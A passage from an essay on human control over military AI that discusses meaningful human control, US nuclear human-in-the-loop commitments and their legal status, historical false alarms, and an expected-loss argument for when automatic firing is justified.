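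The missing minimum is more worrying given evidence that the Pentagon does not always follow its own AI guidelines. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report on ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office that teaches people these principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, a flexible standard depends on the people who apply it, and the Pentagon seems to have few people assigned to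 explain it to them.

Many critics would prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. "Meaningful" sounds as vague as "appropriate", but it requires at least some human control, whereas the appropriate amount of human judgement at the time of an attack might be none.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for meaningful human control. The system's behaviour must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. It must also be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person who understood what the system could do and recognised their own responsibility for it. Patriot seems to fail the first condition in the Tornado case, because the most important fact, that the aircraft was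 friendly, had no effect on the classification. The second condition is harder to judge, because the crew did not know how the software tended to fail, but somebody who ran the Army's tests did, and the condition allows that person to be far from the battery.

These conditions do not require approval of each attack, so someone who accepts Ekelhof's account could accept them too. The disagreement is over whether a human role that ends before launch can be enough. At a congressional hearing that Military Times covered, Anna Mysyshyn, who studies AI governance in Ukraine, warned that late approval can also be meaningless, because "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Joseph Chapa, a former officer who writes on military ethics, suggested asking how a system fails in a given environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. A tester's answers to those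 questions could be proved wrong, unlike an answer to whether the level of judgement is appropriate.

### The nuclear rule and its current status

The Biden administration's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In October 2024, a framework issued alongside Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 prohibited agencies from using AI to remove that human from the loop.

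The second text has probably lapsed, because Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it calls for a classified annex, which may contain a replacement. The posture review stated one administration's policy, and a later president can depart from it without anyone's approval.

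Congress put a more durable rule in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, since a presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute. Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. But the section uses the word "should", and the principle covers executing a decision, not informing one. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement also leaves out informing that decision. The part of the rule about what the president is told therefore has the weakest footing today.

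### What "informing" adds

A rule about executing protects human control of the "act" stage of Boyd's loop, and a rule that the president decides protects the "decide" stage. If those were the only rules, software could detect a missile launch, classify it as an attack, and show "attack confirmed, 99%" to a president with minutes to choose. The president would be in the loop only in the limited sense that an officer who approves a rating is. The word "informing" extends the rule to observation and orientation by requiring people to take part in the critical steps that produce the president's picture of the situation.

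The word "critical" leaves room for much automation in early warning. Neither the posture review nor the 2024 framework listed which functions software may perform, so the following table is an interpretation.

| Step | OODA stage | What software could do alone | Where a person is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Observe | Pick up a rocket's heat; compare satellite and radar data | Nowhere, if people can still see the raw detections |
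| Judging whether it is an attack | Orient | Calculate where missiles will land; flag faulty sensors | In concluding that an attack is under way and telling the president |
| Choosing a response | Decide | Calculate the likely effects of an option | In advising the president, who decides |
| Launching | Act | Encrypt and transmit messages | In carrying out the order |

Some cases don't fit neatly into any one row of the table. A filter that deletes detections it classifies as sunlight on clouds affects what everyone later believes, even though it only cleans the data. A language model that summarises intelligence for the president's advisers could do the same by leaving out one doubtful report. On a sensible reading, both need a person who can check what the software removed.

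Two false alarms show what such a person can contribute. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air-defence headquarters showed a huge Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellite system could not make that kind of judgement about how wars start. Petrov's judgement was also partly a guess, and another officer might have guessed differently.

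The nuclear rule shares a weakness with the directive. It specifies where in the process a person must be involved, but not what that person must know or how much time they must have. An officer who forwards every alarm within ten seconds might comply with its wording.

### Why the lines fall in different places

Automatic firing makes sense when the expected loss from waiting for a person is greater than the expected harm from firing by mistake. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the extra loss from waiting and *F* the harm of firing at a false alarm, this condition is *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*. The two domains differ on all three quantities.

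For a ship in open sea with no other aircraft nearby, *L* may be the loss of the crew and *F* some wasted ammunition, so the gun should fire even if *p* is low. For a nuclear launch, *F* is a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened, and *p* is small because real attacks are rare. Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years on average and a false alarm once in 10. Then about 1% of alarms are real, and *L* would have to be more than about 100 times *F* to justify a launch. If a second, independent sensor wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 100, *p* rises to 50% when both sensors report an attack, and *L* would still have to exceed *F*.

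The argument that a weapon must fire faster than a human can decide almost certainly doesn't extend to nuclear launch. A president who waits might lose missiles in silos, but submarines at sea could still retaliate the next day. The president would also usually have more time than a Phalanx operator, who might have 19 seconds against a fast missile. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so if detection, assessment and transmission of the order used 20 minutes, the president would have 10 minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could leave almost no time.

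Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that this shrinking time is a reason for the United States to consider an automated response. An enemy who hoped to win by killing the president first would have to reconsider if retaliation did not depend on the president. The argument is sound but incomplete, because an automated response would raise *L* only in a surprise attack on the leadership, while the system would be exposed to false alarms every day. Arranging for other people to take over command would also address much of the danger of such an attack.

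Reversibility matters less than one might expect. Nobody can recall a nuclear missile, but the same is true of Phalanx's bullets and, apparently, a Harpy. These weapons differ in whether anyone can fix the system after a mistake. The Army rewrote Patriot's software after three airmen died, but after a mistaken nuclear launch there might be nobody able to make such changes.

These differences are matters of degree, and some conventional attacks are closer to nuclear ones. A munition that searches for radars might find one in a nuclear power's early-warning network. Directive 3000.09 would allow the search without anyone approving that strike, provided the weapon had passed its reviews. After the strike, the other side's officers would have lost radar coverage of part of the sky and would have to decide what to tell their president.
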